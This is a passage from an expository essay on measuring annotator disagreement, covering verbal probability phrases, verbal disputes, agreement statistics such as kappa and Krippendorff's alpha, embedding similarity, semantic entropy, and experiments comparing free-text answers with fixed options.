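Experiments only partly support the idea that organizations can solve this problem by defining their terms, and the results depend heavily on where readers find the definitions. In the 2009 study, volunteers who could open the IPCC's official table whenever they liked gave ranges that lay fully within the official ones 13.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for volunteers who had no table. These figures exclude "more likely than not", which the table did not list. Printing a numerical range beside each phrase helped more. With the numbers, 41 percent of best estimates fell outside the official range, compared with 53 percent without them.

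Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with 924 people and eight statements from American intelligence reports. The official ranges did not overlap, which made them less confusing than the IPCC's. The researchers scored each reader's range by dividing the width it shared with the official range by the total width the two covered together. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range was 5 to 20 percent, the score would be 10/19, or about 53 percent.

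| How readers could see the official numbers | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| By holding the mouse over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only 47 percent of the people with the link opened the table, which helps to explain why it made so little difference. Even readers who saw the numbers put 18 percent of their best estimates outside the official range. The gain from brackets may come partly from people repeating the numbers on the screen. This would still be successful communication, but readers would be relying mostly on the numbers.

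Organizations can also change the definitions to suit their readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived ranges from how people ordinarily use the phrases. According to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, the researchers fitted the ranges to answers from Americans and tested them on answers from Australia and Britain. The new ranges matched more of the estimates there than the IPCC's did (about 40 percent compared with 26 percent), but most estimates still did not match.

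Marchio (2014) recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had printed Kent's table inside the covers of its estimates, began adding percentages to some reports in January 1976. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages. Their approval does not show that they understood the reports any better, and the readers who did not reply may have felt differently.

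These studies mostly tested readers, so they provide less evidence about whether writers would apply the definitions consistently. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters who had been trained to match particular phrases to particular numbers. When the context changed, the forecasters' interpretations still varied as much as other people's.

The simplest lesson for annotation is to ask for the probability as a number and let annotators add comments. But people who give the same number may still have different events in mind. Budescu and colleagues point to an IPCC sentence that calls a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation very unlikely. Readers may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt, as well as about the probability. Similarly, ten annotators could all put the chance of harm at 80 percent while some are thinking of hurt feelings and others of an overdose.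 A comment might reveal that difference.

### Disagreements about words

Philosophers also distinguish disputes about the world from disputes about language. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel circles the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People argue about whether the man goes around the squirrel. They agree on how both move, but some take "go around" to mean passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, while others take it to mean being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once they separate these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

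Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. He also describes verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence partly or wholly because they understand a key term differently.

Two annotators may both write "could be risky" when one uses "risky" for likely dangers and the other for dangers that are merely conceivable. Or they may share a meaning so loose that it fits estimates of both 20 and 80 percent. The Board's "serious possibility" could have hidden disagreement in either way. Agreeing on a definition would remove a difference in meaning, but a loose phrase has to be replaced with a more precise one. Broad principles raise the same problem, since people can endorse the same rule and apply it differently.

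Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and asking whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they cannot say "planet". If the Board members had dropped "serious possibility" and given their odds, they would have found a real disagreement. Kent's question had much the same effect. The test can fail when a language has no other words for the subject. If "good" were its only moral term, banning the word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement.

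The test also helps when people express one judgment in different words. Suppose five annotators all put the chance of harm at 80 percent, but some write "dangerous" while others write "likely to hurt someone". A program that counts each wording as a separate opinion will report a disagreement that does not exist. Asking the annotators for their odds would correct the error. This problem also affects measures of agreement between texts.

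A verbal dispute can still matter. Chalmers gives the example of law, where people's lives may depend on what counts as "murder" or "marriage". Similarly, annotators who agree on everything else about a post may differ over whether to call it hate speech, and a platform's policy may depend on that term. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a dispute verbal. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some verbal disputes. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* discusses Brendan Balcerak Jackson's view that people can have a merely verbal dispute about a question that is itself substantive. A project should therefore not discard a disagreement just because it is about a word.

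### The same paraphrase, different labels

In a study of euphemisms, annotators' labels showed disagreement that their written answers did not. Annotators for *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (Gavidia, Lee and colleagues, 2022) read sentences containing a marked term, labeled the term as euphemistic or not, and wrote what they took it to mean. In a sentence about people who stay "slim" on a diet of plant foods, all four annotators whose answers the study reproduces explained the word as "skinny", but one labeled it a euphemism and three did not. For "able-bodied", three wrote "not disabled" and one wrote "opposite of disabled", but their labels split two to two.

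Anyone who saw only the paraphrases would conclude that the annotators agreed. This is partly because the instructions asked for a direct, concise meaning that would fit into the sentence, and did not require annotators to justify the label. They could agree on what "slim" meant but disagree about whether the writer chose it to soften something. Gavidia and colleagues suggest that such disagreements came from judgments about nuance or the speaker's intent.

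Chalmers's test would be to ask the annotators to describe the case without the word "euphemism". If they disagreed about whether the writer was avoiding a harsher word, their dispute would be about the writer. If they agreed about the writer's intent but not about whether an ordinary polite word counts as a euphemism, their dispute would be verbal. The labels and paraphrases don't show which it was, although one of the three annotators who called "slim" literal added "physical description", which hints at a reason.

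For other terms, the paraphrases were more informative than the labels. One sentence called a Palestinian woman who throws stones a "freedom fighter". Three annotators treated the term as literal, and one of them explained it as "a person who fights for freedom". The fourth labeled it a euphemism for someone who "uses violence to achieve political goals". These paraphrases make the reason for the split fairly clear. Paraphrases also showed differences between annotators who had chosen the same label. Two annotators marked "collateral damage" as literal in a sentence about the Americans killed in Benghazi, but one explained it as "damage as consequence" and the other as "a talking point".

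### Disagreement in name only

For ToxiREX, Schouten and colleagues asked each annotator to choose the main toxic implication of a Reddit comment, write it down, and then answer fixed questions about it. Annotators who chose different implications were in effect answering different questions, even though the wording was the same. This difference is not a verbal dispute in Chalmers's sense, because the annotators may have agreed on what every word meant.

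In their later review, the annotators called a difference "orthogonal" if they accepted each other's answers. This category covered 0 to 34 percent of the comments, depending on the question. They called a difference "subjective" if they disagreed but recognized the other answer as a valid reading. They used "disjunct" for differences they could not explain in any of these ways or as errors. These were usually fundamental disagreements about what the comment meant.

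One comment described police violence at a protest in Belgium. A template turned the annotators' answers into sentences with two different meanings: that the police had behaved badly, or that they had behaved badly compared with the protesters. The annotators accepted both. Another commenter wanted to put members of Antifa, a far-left movement, and the Proud Boys, a far-right one, in one cell to fight it out. One annotator's answers implied harm to both groups, and another's implied harm to Antifa compared with the Proud Boys. The annotators classified this difference as disjunct.

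The two sets of sentences look similar, and a reader could not have sorted them reliably without help. The annotators could sort them because they knew what they had meant and could discuss it with one another. They were using information from outside the record, the only case where the data-processing inequality does not apply.

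## Measuring agreement between free-text answers

ToxiREX brought its annotators together to discuss their differences, but most projects cannot do this. They have only the written answers, often thousands of them, so researchers calculate an agreement score. For categorical labels, the usual scores count identical answers. Free-text answers are rarely identical, so scoring them requires a rule for how similar two texts are. The same answers can look almost unanimous or deeply divided depending on that rule.

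### Why kappa fails

For two annotators, James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, gives Cohen's kappa as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators gave the same answer. $P_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer.

Suppose two annotators each comment on 100 posts, and no two of the 200 comments are identical. The annotators never match, so $P_o$ is 0. Neither ever uses the other's wording, so $P_e$ and kappa are also 0. Kappa would be 0 whether they paraphrased or contradicted each other on every post. Fleiss's kappa, which pools all the annotators' answers to estimate chance agreement, would be about −0.005 in both cases.

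### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha avoids this problem because it can give partial credit for similar answers. It needs a distance function, a rule that assigns a number to how far apart two annotations are. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, give its general form:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\hat{D}_o}{\hat{D}_e}$$

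The observed distance $\hat{D}_o$ is the average distance between two answers to the same item. The expected distance $\hat{D}_e$ is the average distance between answers to different items, which stand in for answers given at random. If answers to the same item are 0.3 apart on average and answers to different items are 0.9 apart, alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Alpha is 1 if all the answers to each item are at zero distance from each other, and 0 if they are, on average, as far apart as answers to different items.

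If the distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others, alpha, like kappa, treats differently worded answers as disagreement even when they mean the same thing. Any improvement has to come from a better distance function.

### How the distance function can reverse the result

Suppose two annotators comment on each of two posts. About post A, one writes "This insults immigrants" and the other "This demeans people who came here from abroad". About post B, one writes "offensive" and the other "not offensive".

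A simple word distance is 1 minus the share of distinct words that appear in both answers. The comments on post A contain ten distinct words and share only "this", so their distance is 0.9. The comments on post B contain two distinct words and share one, so their distance is 0.5. This example assumes that a good measure of meaning would give a distance of 0.1 for post A and 1.0 for post B and, for simplicity, that comments on different posts are 1.0 apart on both measures. The scores in the table come from applying alpha's formula to one post at a time.

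| Post | Word distance | Score from words | Meaning distance | Score from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: paraphrases of one view | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B: opposite views | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Post A is more disputed than post B when measured by word distance, but less disputed when measured by meaning distance. A project that sent its most disputed post to an expert would therefore send the wrong one if it compared words. Alpha for both posts together is 0.30 with word distance and 0.45 with meaning distance, and neither figure shows that the order of the posts is reversed.

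### Alpha on seven annotation tasks

Braylan and colleagues found two problems when they tested alpha with several distance functions on seven kinds of annotation: emotion ratings of headlines, translations, boxes around objects in images, key points on images, names marked in news articles, grammatical trees and ranked lists.

Krippendorff's alpha is hard to interpret. Even with the distance function that gave the highest alpha for each task, it ranged from 0.21 for the emotion ratings to 0.88 for the trees, although most of the datasets were reliable. Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value, but alpha for the translations never exceeded 0.45. Alpha compares two average distances and ignores how widely the distances vary around them. Braylan and colleagues invented two datasets to show this, both with an alpha of 0.33. In one, the distances within items overlap heavily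 with the distances between items. In the other, they barely overlap, so the annotators clearly agree more than chance would predict.

The other problem is that alpha depends on the distance function, but a higher alpha doesn't reliably indicate a better function. The translation data contained about ten English versions of each of 250 Japanese sentences. Edit distance counts the words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one version into another. It gave a higher alpha than BLEU or GLEU, which researchers designed for judging translations.

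Braylan and colleagues therefore propose two measures that compare the whole range of distances:

- **KS**, from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, looks for the distance at which the share of same-item pairs that are at least that close most exceeds the share of different-item pairs.
- **σ** is the share of same-item pairs that are closer together than about 95 percent of different-item pairs. It is 0.26 for the invented dataset with heavy overlap and 0.98 for the other.

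They recommend choosing the distance function with the highest KS and then reporting σ. The table shows the results for the translations.

| Distance function | Alpha | KS | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GLEU (a variant for single sentences) | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore (a language model's representations of words) | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

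KS ranks the four in the order that earlier research on translation would suggest. σ is easier to explain than alpha, but still varies from 54 to 90 percent for the same translations. Braylan and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because a crude distance function can miss real agreement.

These measures suit translation better than judgments about a post. Two good translations of a sentence should resemble each other more than translations of different sentences. But comments on a post about immigrants will probably all mention immigrants, whatever the annotators think of the post. "Offensive to immigrants" and "not offensive to immigrants" are closer to each other than either is to a comment about a football match. A distance function that captured only the topic could score very well on KS and σ even if the annotators were evenly split. Alpha has the same weakness because it uses the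 same comparison between items. A stricter test would check whether the distance function also separates comments on the same post by people who chose opposite labels.

### Embeddings and the pull of the topic

Researchers often estimate the distance in meaning between texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent texts. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists and is 1 when they point the same way. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on persuasion and manipulation in teenagers' communication, uses cosine similarity to measure agreement between free-text answers.

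Embeddings strongly reflect a text's topic, which can hide differences between people. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, using the sentence pairs that four people labeled and explained for VariErr. They trained a classifier on 250 items to guess which annotator had written an explanation, then tested it on 250 others. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

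With raw embeddings of the sentence pair, label and explanation together, the classifier was right 41.9 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues then reduced the influence of the item. They made one embedding $x$ of the sentence pair and another, $e$, of the label and explanation, both scaled to length 1, and subtracted the part of $e$ that pointed in the same direction as $x$:

$$r = e - (e \cdot x)\,x$$

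With $r$ rescaled to length 1, accuracy rose to 56.5 percent. A classifier trained on averages of 50 annotations by the same person was right 96.4 percent of the time. Averaging cancels out much of what is particular to each item and leaves what the annotator does repeatedly.

The annotators therefore differed in stable ways that were hard to see in any one explanation. However, the averages describe a person's habits across many items, so they do not measure disagreement on a particular item. Some of those habits are only matters of style. Simple features such as length and number of sentences identified the author 50.2 percent of the time, and two annotators with the same view could have embeddings that are far apart because one writes more than the other. Style did not explain all of the differences, since annotators remained almost perfectly recognizable in groups of explanations after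 Chen and colleagues removed what such features could predict. But the embeddings also included the labels, which the four annotators used at different rates.

A more direct test compares texts that contradict each other. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took correct answers to factual questions and changed only the key fact, for example by replacing Paris with Madrid as the capital of France. Over 1,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity between the original and the altered answer was 0.91. If two annotators contradicted each other in this way on every question, and answers to different questions had an average similarity of 0.4, alpha would still be 1 − 0.09/0.6, or 0.85.

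In *Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies*, Pronesti, Bettencourt-Silva and colleagues (2025) nevertheless took similarities of 0.95 for research questions and 0.90 for treatment names as a sign of strong agreement on meaning. Four annotators had checked the questions, which a language model had written about medical trials, along with the names of the treatments being compared, and edited them where necessary.

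The annotators all started from the same text, so their versions would have been similar even if they disagreed about what needed changing. They did disagree about this, with one changing a third of the questions and another changing every one. Kappa for whether to make a change was 0.06 for the questions and 0.55 for the names. They may still have agreed on what the questions meant, since many edits only spelled out abbreviations or added a missing comparison. But a similarity of 0.95 can't show this without a baseline, such as the similarity between versions that ask about different treatments.

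Cosine similarity carries some information about people's reasoning. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compared explanations in VariErr and a similar dataset, LiveNLI. Similarity between explanations was more closely related to whether annotators had used the same type of reasoning than to whether they had chosen the same label. Cosine similarity is therefore more useful for comparing reasons than for detecting opposite conclusions.

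Human ratings of the distance between texts are uncertain too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.61 for form but 0.33 for meaning. Yet two raters were within one point of each other almost as often on meaning (81.5 percent of comparisons) as on form (84.1 percent). Alpha may be lower for meaning because those ratings covered a narrower range, which would make close ratings more likely by chance.

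### Grouping answers by meaning

Another approach is to sort answers into groups with the same meaning and treat the groups like labels. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) do this in *Semantic Uncertainty* to estimate a language model's uncertainty. They have the model answer a question several times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. Researchers can calculate the same measure for answers from several annotators, much as they calculate the entropy of label votes.

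Kuhn and colleagues use a language model trained to judge entailment, meaning whether one text implies another, and group two answers together if each entails the other. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. It includes the question with each answer because "Paris" implies nothing by itself but is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris" as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

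In one of their examples, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 1.36 bits. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.47 bits.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also describe a version of this measure that needs only the number of answers in each group, so it is easy to apply to people's answers. Suppose ten annotators comment on a post, each in different words. Three find it offensive because it mocks immigrants, two because it contains swearing, and five find it harmless.

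| How a program groups the answers | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All together, because they concern the same post | 10 | 0 bits |
| By whether the post is offensive | 5, 5 | 1.00 bit |
| By that judgment and the reason for it | 3, 2, 5 | 1.49 bits |
| By exact wording | Ten groups of 1 | 3.32 bits |

Grouping answers too coarsely hides disagreement, while grouping them too finely counts differences in wording as disagreement. Within those limits, the right level depends on the purpose. A moderator deciding whether to remove the post needs to know that the annotators were evenly split. Someone revising the rules on swearing also needs to know their reasons.

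Programs can group answers that contradict each other or separate answers that agree. A program that relied on embeddings would probably put the contradictory answers that Hoche and colleagues tested in one group. When they tested entailment models, pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming the capital, got an average similarity of only 0.29. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which the program separated answers that gave a television service's launch date as 1 October 1998 from one that gave only the year. The distinction was probably irrelevant to the question, but separating the answers made the model look uncertain.

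Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their entailment program's decisions by hand and found accuracies of 92.7 and 95.5 percent on two sets of factual questions. Annotators' explanations are likely to be harder for the program to judge, because they often overlap only in part. "It mocks immigrants and swears at them" implies "It mocks immigrants", but not the other way around, so the program would put the two in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with biographies, so they split each one into individual claims, wrote a question for each claim, and compared the answers. Researchers could likewise split annotators' explanations into separate reasons.

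There is no settled way to group answers by meaning. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces entailment with embeddings trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Hoche and colleagues trained their own model to compare answers in light of the question, which improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests. However, to build their training data, they assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, and many questions put to annotators have no correct answer that could be used this way.

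The choice of measure also depends on computing time. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, used artificial data to test ways of measuring agreement between open-ended labels. Embeddings were fast but had trouble distinguishing similar concepts. Large language models were promising but too slow for estimating chance agreement, so the researchers suggest entailment models as a compromise. Estimating chance agreement takes the most computation because it compares answers across items. With ten answers to each of 250 items, there are 11,250 pairs within items and more than 3.1 million between them, although researchers can use a sample.

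Even perfect grouping would leave a problem with small samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that semantic entropy is usually too low when it comes from about ten answers, because rare meanings don't appear. One correction uses the number of groups that contain a single answer. If $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups and $f_1$ of these have one member, the estimated number of meanings is

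$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

If ten answers fall into five groups, three of which have only one member, the formula gives an estimate of about seven meanings in total. It is undefined when every answer is in its own group, because the denominator is then 0. The estimate can also be too high if the program has split paraphrases into separate groups, because each paraphrase left alone in a group counts as evidence of unseen views.

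### Synonyms and real differences

Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, analyzed 459,861 questions about pictures, each with short typed answers from ten workers. They removed differences in capitalization, punctuation and articles, wrote numbers as digits, and counted the distinct answers. Most questions had no more than three. For photographs, all ten workers agreed on 54 percent of yes-or-no questions but only 22 percent of questions that called for something other than yes, no or a number. Questions of the latter kind leave room for more opinions and also for more ways to express the same one.

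Annotators gave ten different answers when asked why a woman's head was blurry. "Minor" and "underage" give the same reason in different words. "Ghost" and "photoshop" are different explanations, and "no" does not answer the question. Combining "minor" and "underage" lowers the entropy only from 3.32 to 3.12 bits, so synonyms account for little of the variation here.

Gurari and Grauman describe the number of distinct answers as an upper limit on diversity, since recognizing synonyms can only reduce that number. But people can write the same words and still disagree, as with "slim" in the euphemism study, so counting distinct wordings can also understate disagreement.

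*Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) studies 44,955 questions about images, each with ten answers that were not all identical. Two-thirds of the questions came from blind people who had photographed something and asked about it. For each question, five other workers looked at the answers and chose one or more of nine reasons for the differences. The table shows how often at least two of the five chose each reason.

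| Reason | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question or picture | "What is this?" about a picture of several objects | 81.3% |
| Different levels of detail | "plane" and "Boeing" | 72.9% |
| Synonyms | "round" and "circular" | 68.3% |
| Careless or irrelevant answers | An inadequate answer to a simple question | 1.1% |

Most questions had several causes of disagreement. In 75 to 80 percent of cases, workers found problems with the answers as well as with the question or picture. In about 20 percent, they found problems only with the question or picture, and very rarely only with the answers. A program that merged synonyms and ignored differences in level of detail would therefore reduce the apparent disagreement on many questions but seldom remove its other causes.

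The workers who chose the reasons had not written the answers, so they were judging what other people meant. Ambiguity does not always produce conflicting views. Asked where the baby elephants were in a picture, people typed "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". A program that groups answers by meaning would correctly separate these answers, and the entropy would be high, but all three people could accept one another's answers.

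## Experiments comparing free answers with fixed options

Someone who typed "on the grass" when asked where the baby elephants were might also have ticked "next to mom and dad" on a list. Researchers have to collect judgments of the same items in both formats to find out what typed answers leave out.

### The same sentences in two formats

Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, compared free answers with fixed options on a large scale. Their task concerns implicit discourse relations, the unstated links between neighboring sentences. In "John missed the bus. He was late to work", readers infer that missing the bus made John late, even without a word such as "therefore". Annotators without linguistic training can identify the relation by inserting a connective, a word or phrase that links the sentences. "As a result" marks a consequence,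 "also" an addition and "then" a later event.

The sentences came from DiscoGeM, a collection of about 6,500 such pairs from novels, Wikipedia and speeches in the European Parliament. In the first round, annotators typed any connective they thought fitted. Because many connectives are ambiguous, the annotators then chose a clearer one from a list that depended on what they had typed. After typing "while", for example, they chose between "at the same time" and "in contrast". About three years later, Yung and Demberg ran a second round in which annotators chose directly from 28 connectives, each standing for one relation. The second round assigned at least ten people to each pair, and the two rounds together produced more than 130,000 annotations.

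| Average per pair of sentences | Typed first | Chosen from the full list |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the labels | 0.353 | 0.460 |
| Share of votes for the most common label | 50.8% | 40.4% |
| Number of different labels | 4.3 | 6.3 |

The entropy figures appear to be scaled so that 1 means equal votes for all 29 possible labels (the 28 relations and "no direct relation"). If so, they equal about 1.7 and 2.2 bits.

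Annotators who typed their answers seemed to agree more. Their answers clustered on common relations, and they used "also" and "as a result" about twice as often as people who had the full list. Yung and Demberg also calculated a winning label for each pair, giving more weight to annotators who usually agreed with the majority, and grouped the winners into broader types of relation. Every type won at least once when annotators had the full list, but half never won when annotators typed first, so anyone who saw only the winning labels would have seen no sign of those types.

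The two rounds had the same winning label on only 42.5 percent of the pairs, but they shared at least one label with more than a fifth of the votes on 70.8 percent. People often noticed the same relations in both formats but favored different ones.

In one pair, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a character hears a groan and sees a shape moving on the floor by the light of a match. Annotators favored "also" when they typed their answers and "then" when they chose from a list. German, French and Czech annotators, who also chose from full lists, favored "then" too. The two readings are compatible, since typing a word meaning "also" doesn't deny that one event came after the other. The typed answers therefore left out a reading that many people would probably have accepted.

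### Other explanations for the difference

The change in annotators between the two rounds does not explain the result. Of the 199 original annotators, 91 returned, and in 3,223 cases one of them labeled the same pair in both formats. Their answers shifted in the same direction as everyone else's. Yung and Demberg also looked at 60 people who had done enough work in both rounds. All 60 used a wider range of relations with the full list, even though they labeled fewer pairs that way on average (525 compared with 621).

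The returning annotators' judgments were also unstable. According to the published counts, a person's two labels for the same pair matched only about 26 percent of the time. When their typed answers had counted as "also", they chose "also" from the fixed options in 164 of 727 cases. Some would have changed their answers even if they had typed both times, but nobody repeated the typing task, so the study cannot show how many of the changes came from the format.

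Quality control also differed between the rounds. In the first round, annotators had to match at least half of the correct answers in a screening test. Researchers then checked their work twice and removed people who performed poorly. In the second round, returning annotators did not retake the test, and nobody monitored their work. The stricter control may have made the first round look more unanimous.

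Some of the extra variety is probably error, as Yung and Demberg acknowledge, and they suggest discarding labels with very few votes. Carelessness may also add more variety when annotators choose from a list than when they type, because a careless annotator will probably type "and" but could click any of the 28 options.

Two findings suggest that error is not the whole explanation. First, rare relations were the single most common choice for some pairs, which usually requires several people to choose the same relation. Second, in the German, French and Czech data, the most common label received between 41.0 and 43.9 percent of the votes on average, close to the 40.4 percent for the English list and well below the 50.8 percent for typed answers. The high agreement therefore seems to come from the typing format.

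People who typed a connective still had to choose from a list afterward, so the experiment did not test typed text alone. Typed words alone might have hidden more disagreement, because a reader would have had to guess what "while" meant. But both formats ended in the same set of labels, so these measures could not detect any distinction in the typed words that the 28 relations did not cover.

### What comes to mind first

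Yung and Demberg suggest that people type the relation that comes to mind most easily, while a list prompts them to consider rarer ones. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* that open survey questions capture what is at the top of people's minds, whereas answer options can draw attention to things they would not have thought of. On this account, disagreement is lost when people write their answers, because they leave out readings that don't come to mind. Prompting does not remove individual differences, since the annotators who used more relations when typing also tended to use more with the list.

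The wording of the task also influences which relations people report. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) compared two ordinary-language methods on about 1,200 pairs of sentences. In one, annotators typed a connective and then clarified it. In the other, they turned one sentence into a question that the other sentence answered. They chose the question's opening words from a list and could edit the rest. If one sentence reports Caesar's assassination and the next a new series of civil wars, an annotator might write "What is the result of Caesar being assassinated?"

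Ten people annotated each pair with each method. On about 88 percent of the pairs, the two methods shared at least one label that two or more people had given. The full sets of such labels matched on only 6 percent. Pyatkin and colleagues also had expert labels for about 600 pairs. The table shows how often at least two annotators gave a label that the experts had not.

| Relation | Typed connectives | Written questions |
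|---|---|---|
| Result | 187 | 110 |
| Concession, where the second sentence goes against what the first suggests | 47 | 15 |
| Contrast | 39 | 84 |
| Succession, where the second sentence describes the earlier event | 3 | 24 |

Pyatkin and colleagues trace several of these differences to particular words. People who typed "however" had to choose among "on the contrary", "despite" and "despite this". They often chose "despite this" because it fits into most sentences, so their answer counted as a concession rather than a contrast. With the question method, some people wrote "After what he left the house?" when they probably meant "What did he do after he left the house?", which reversed the order of events.

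Annotators who used questions also identified relations that people rarely expressed with a connective. In *Animal Farm*, a character volunteers for extra work, and the next sentence gives his motto, "I will work harder!" Several annotators used a question to mark the extra work as an example of the motto. English has no common connective for an example that comes before the general point, and people who typed connectives mostly chose ones that signal a result.

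Not all of the extra labels are mistakes, because the experts gave only one label to most of the pairs from one of the two sources. A separate group of annotators used each method, so some of the differences may come from the annotators rather than the methods. But each method produces consistent patterns, and combining the two can bring the labels closer to the experts'. In a simulation, Pyatkin and colleagues replaced the typed method's "result" labels with labels from the question method. The share of Wikipedia pairs with at least one label in common with the experts rose from 85.3 to 91.3 percent.

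### When the list is too short

In survey research, the best-known comparison of open and closed questions gave nearly the opposite result. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some chose from a card with five options, while others answered in their own words. Salganik recounts in *Wiki surveys* that nearly 60 percent of the open answers fell outside the five options. Kalton and Schuman (1982) give the breakdown in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*.

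| Preference | Chosen from the card | Given in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours and free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction or liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
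| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Some of the gap depends on how the researchers sorted the open answers. They matched "a feeling of accomplishment" with answers about stimulating work, but people who mentioned satisfaction might also have chosen that option. Even if all of them had, the total would be 38.3 percent, well below 59.1.

Schuman and Presser then wrote a new list based on the open answers and repeated the comparison. The new options covered only 58 percent of the answers people volunteered. The two formats also still differed somewhat in how many people gave the answers common to both.

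Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports a similar pattern in a survey after the 2008 American presidential election, which asked people what issue mattered most to their vote. When the economy was one of five options, 58 percent chose it, while 35 percent named it in an open answer. Of those who answered the open question, 43 percent named something outside the five options, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the list and were free to name another issue.

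In both the survey and the discourse experiment, people gave an answer more often when it was on a list, which could explain both results. The job card had only five options, so people with different priorities gave the same few answers. The list of connectives had 28 and covered the researchers' whole classification, so people's answers varied more. Typed connectives also had to be assigned to that classification, while open answers about jobs could lead to new categories. An experiment that assigns every typed answer to an existing label will always miss such new categories, which are the main advantage of free text.

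The job survey also asked people about their own preferences, while annotators who label a pair of sentences are judging the same item. But annotators often face questions closer to the survey's, such as why a chatbot's answer is bad, where nobody has a complete list of the possible reasons.

The format can determine whether groups appear to disagree. With the first job card, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference. With later versions of the card, people with more education cared less about job security, but the open answers showed no clear trend. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that the closed answers were sometimes more valid. In a passage that Rosenfeld Media quotes, Schuman and Presser call eliminating open questions entirely "a serious mistake", though they did not conclude that open questions were better.

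### Answers that people leave out

An open answer can also make people seem to differ when they don't. When people in 17 advanced economies described what made their lives meaningful, they tended to mention only the first one or two things they thought of, according to Pew Research Center's *What Makes Life Meaningful?* Family was often one of these, while people who mentioned pets usually mentioned several other things. Someone who didn't mention pets may value them as much as someone who did. Researchers using a fixed list would ask both people about pets directly.

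Longer answers also cover more topics. Affluent and educated people tended to write or say more, which made them look unusually interested in rare topics. Pew's researchers therefore adjusted for the number of topics in each answer before comparing groups.

Other people give no answer at all. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that, on average, about 18 percent of people skip an open question in the center's online surveys, compared with 1 to 2 percent for a closed question. More people skipped questions that needed more thought. The highest rate, 52 percent, was for a question about further measures to reduce inequality between Black and White Americans. If the people who skip a question hold different views from those who answer, free text can hide disagreement because the views of those who skip are never recorded.

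### Moving the disagreement to the coders

To count open answers, researchers usually sort them into categories, a step called coding. When coders disagree about where an answer belongs, someone has to decide.

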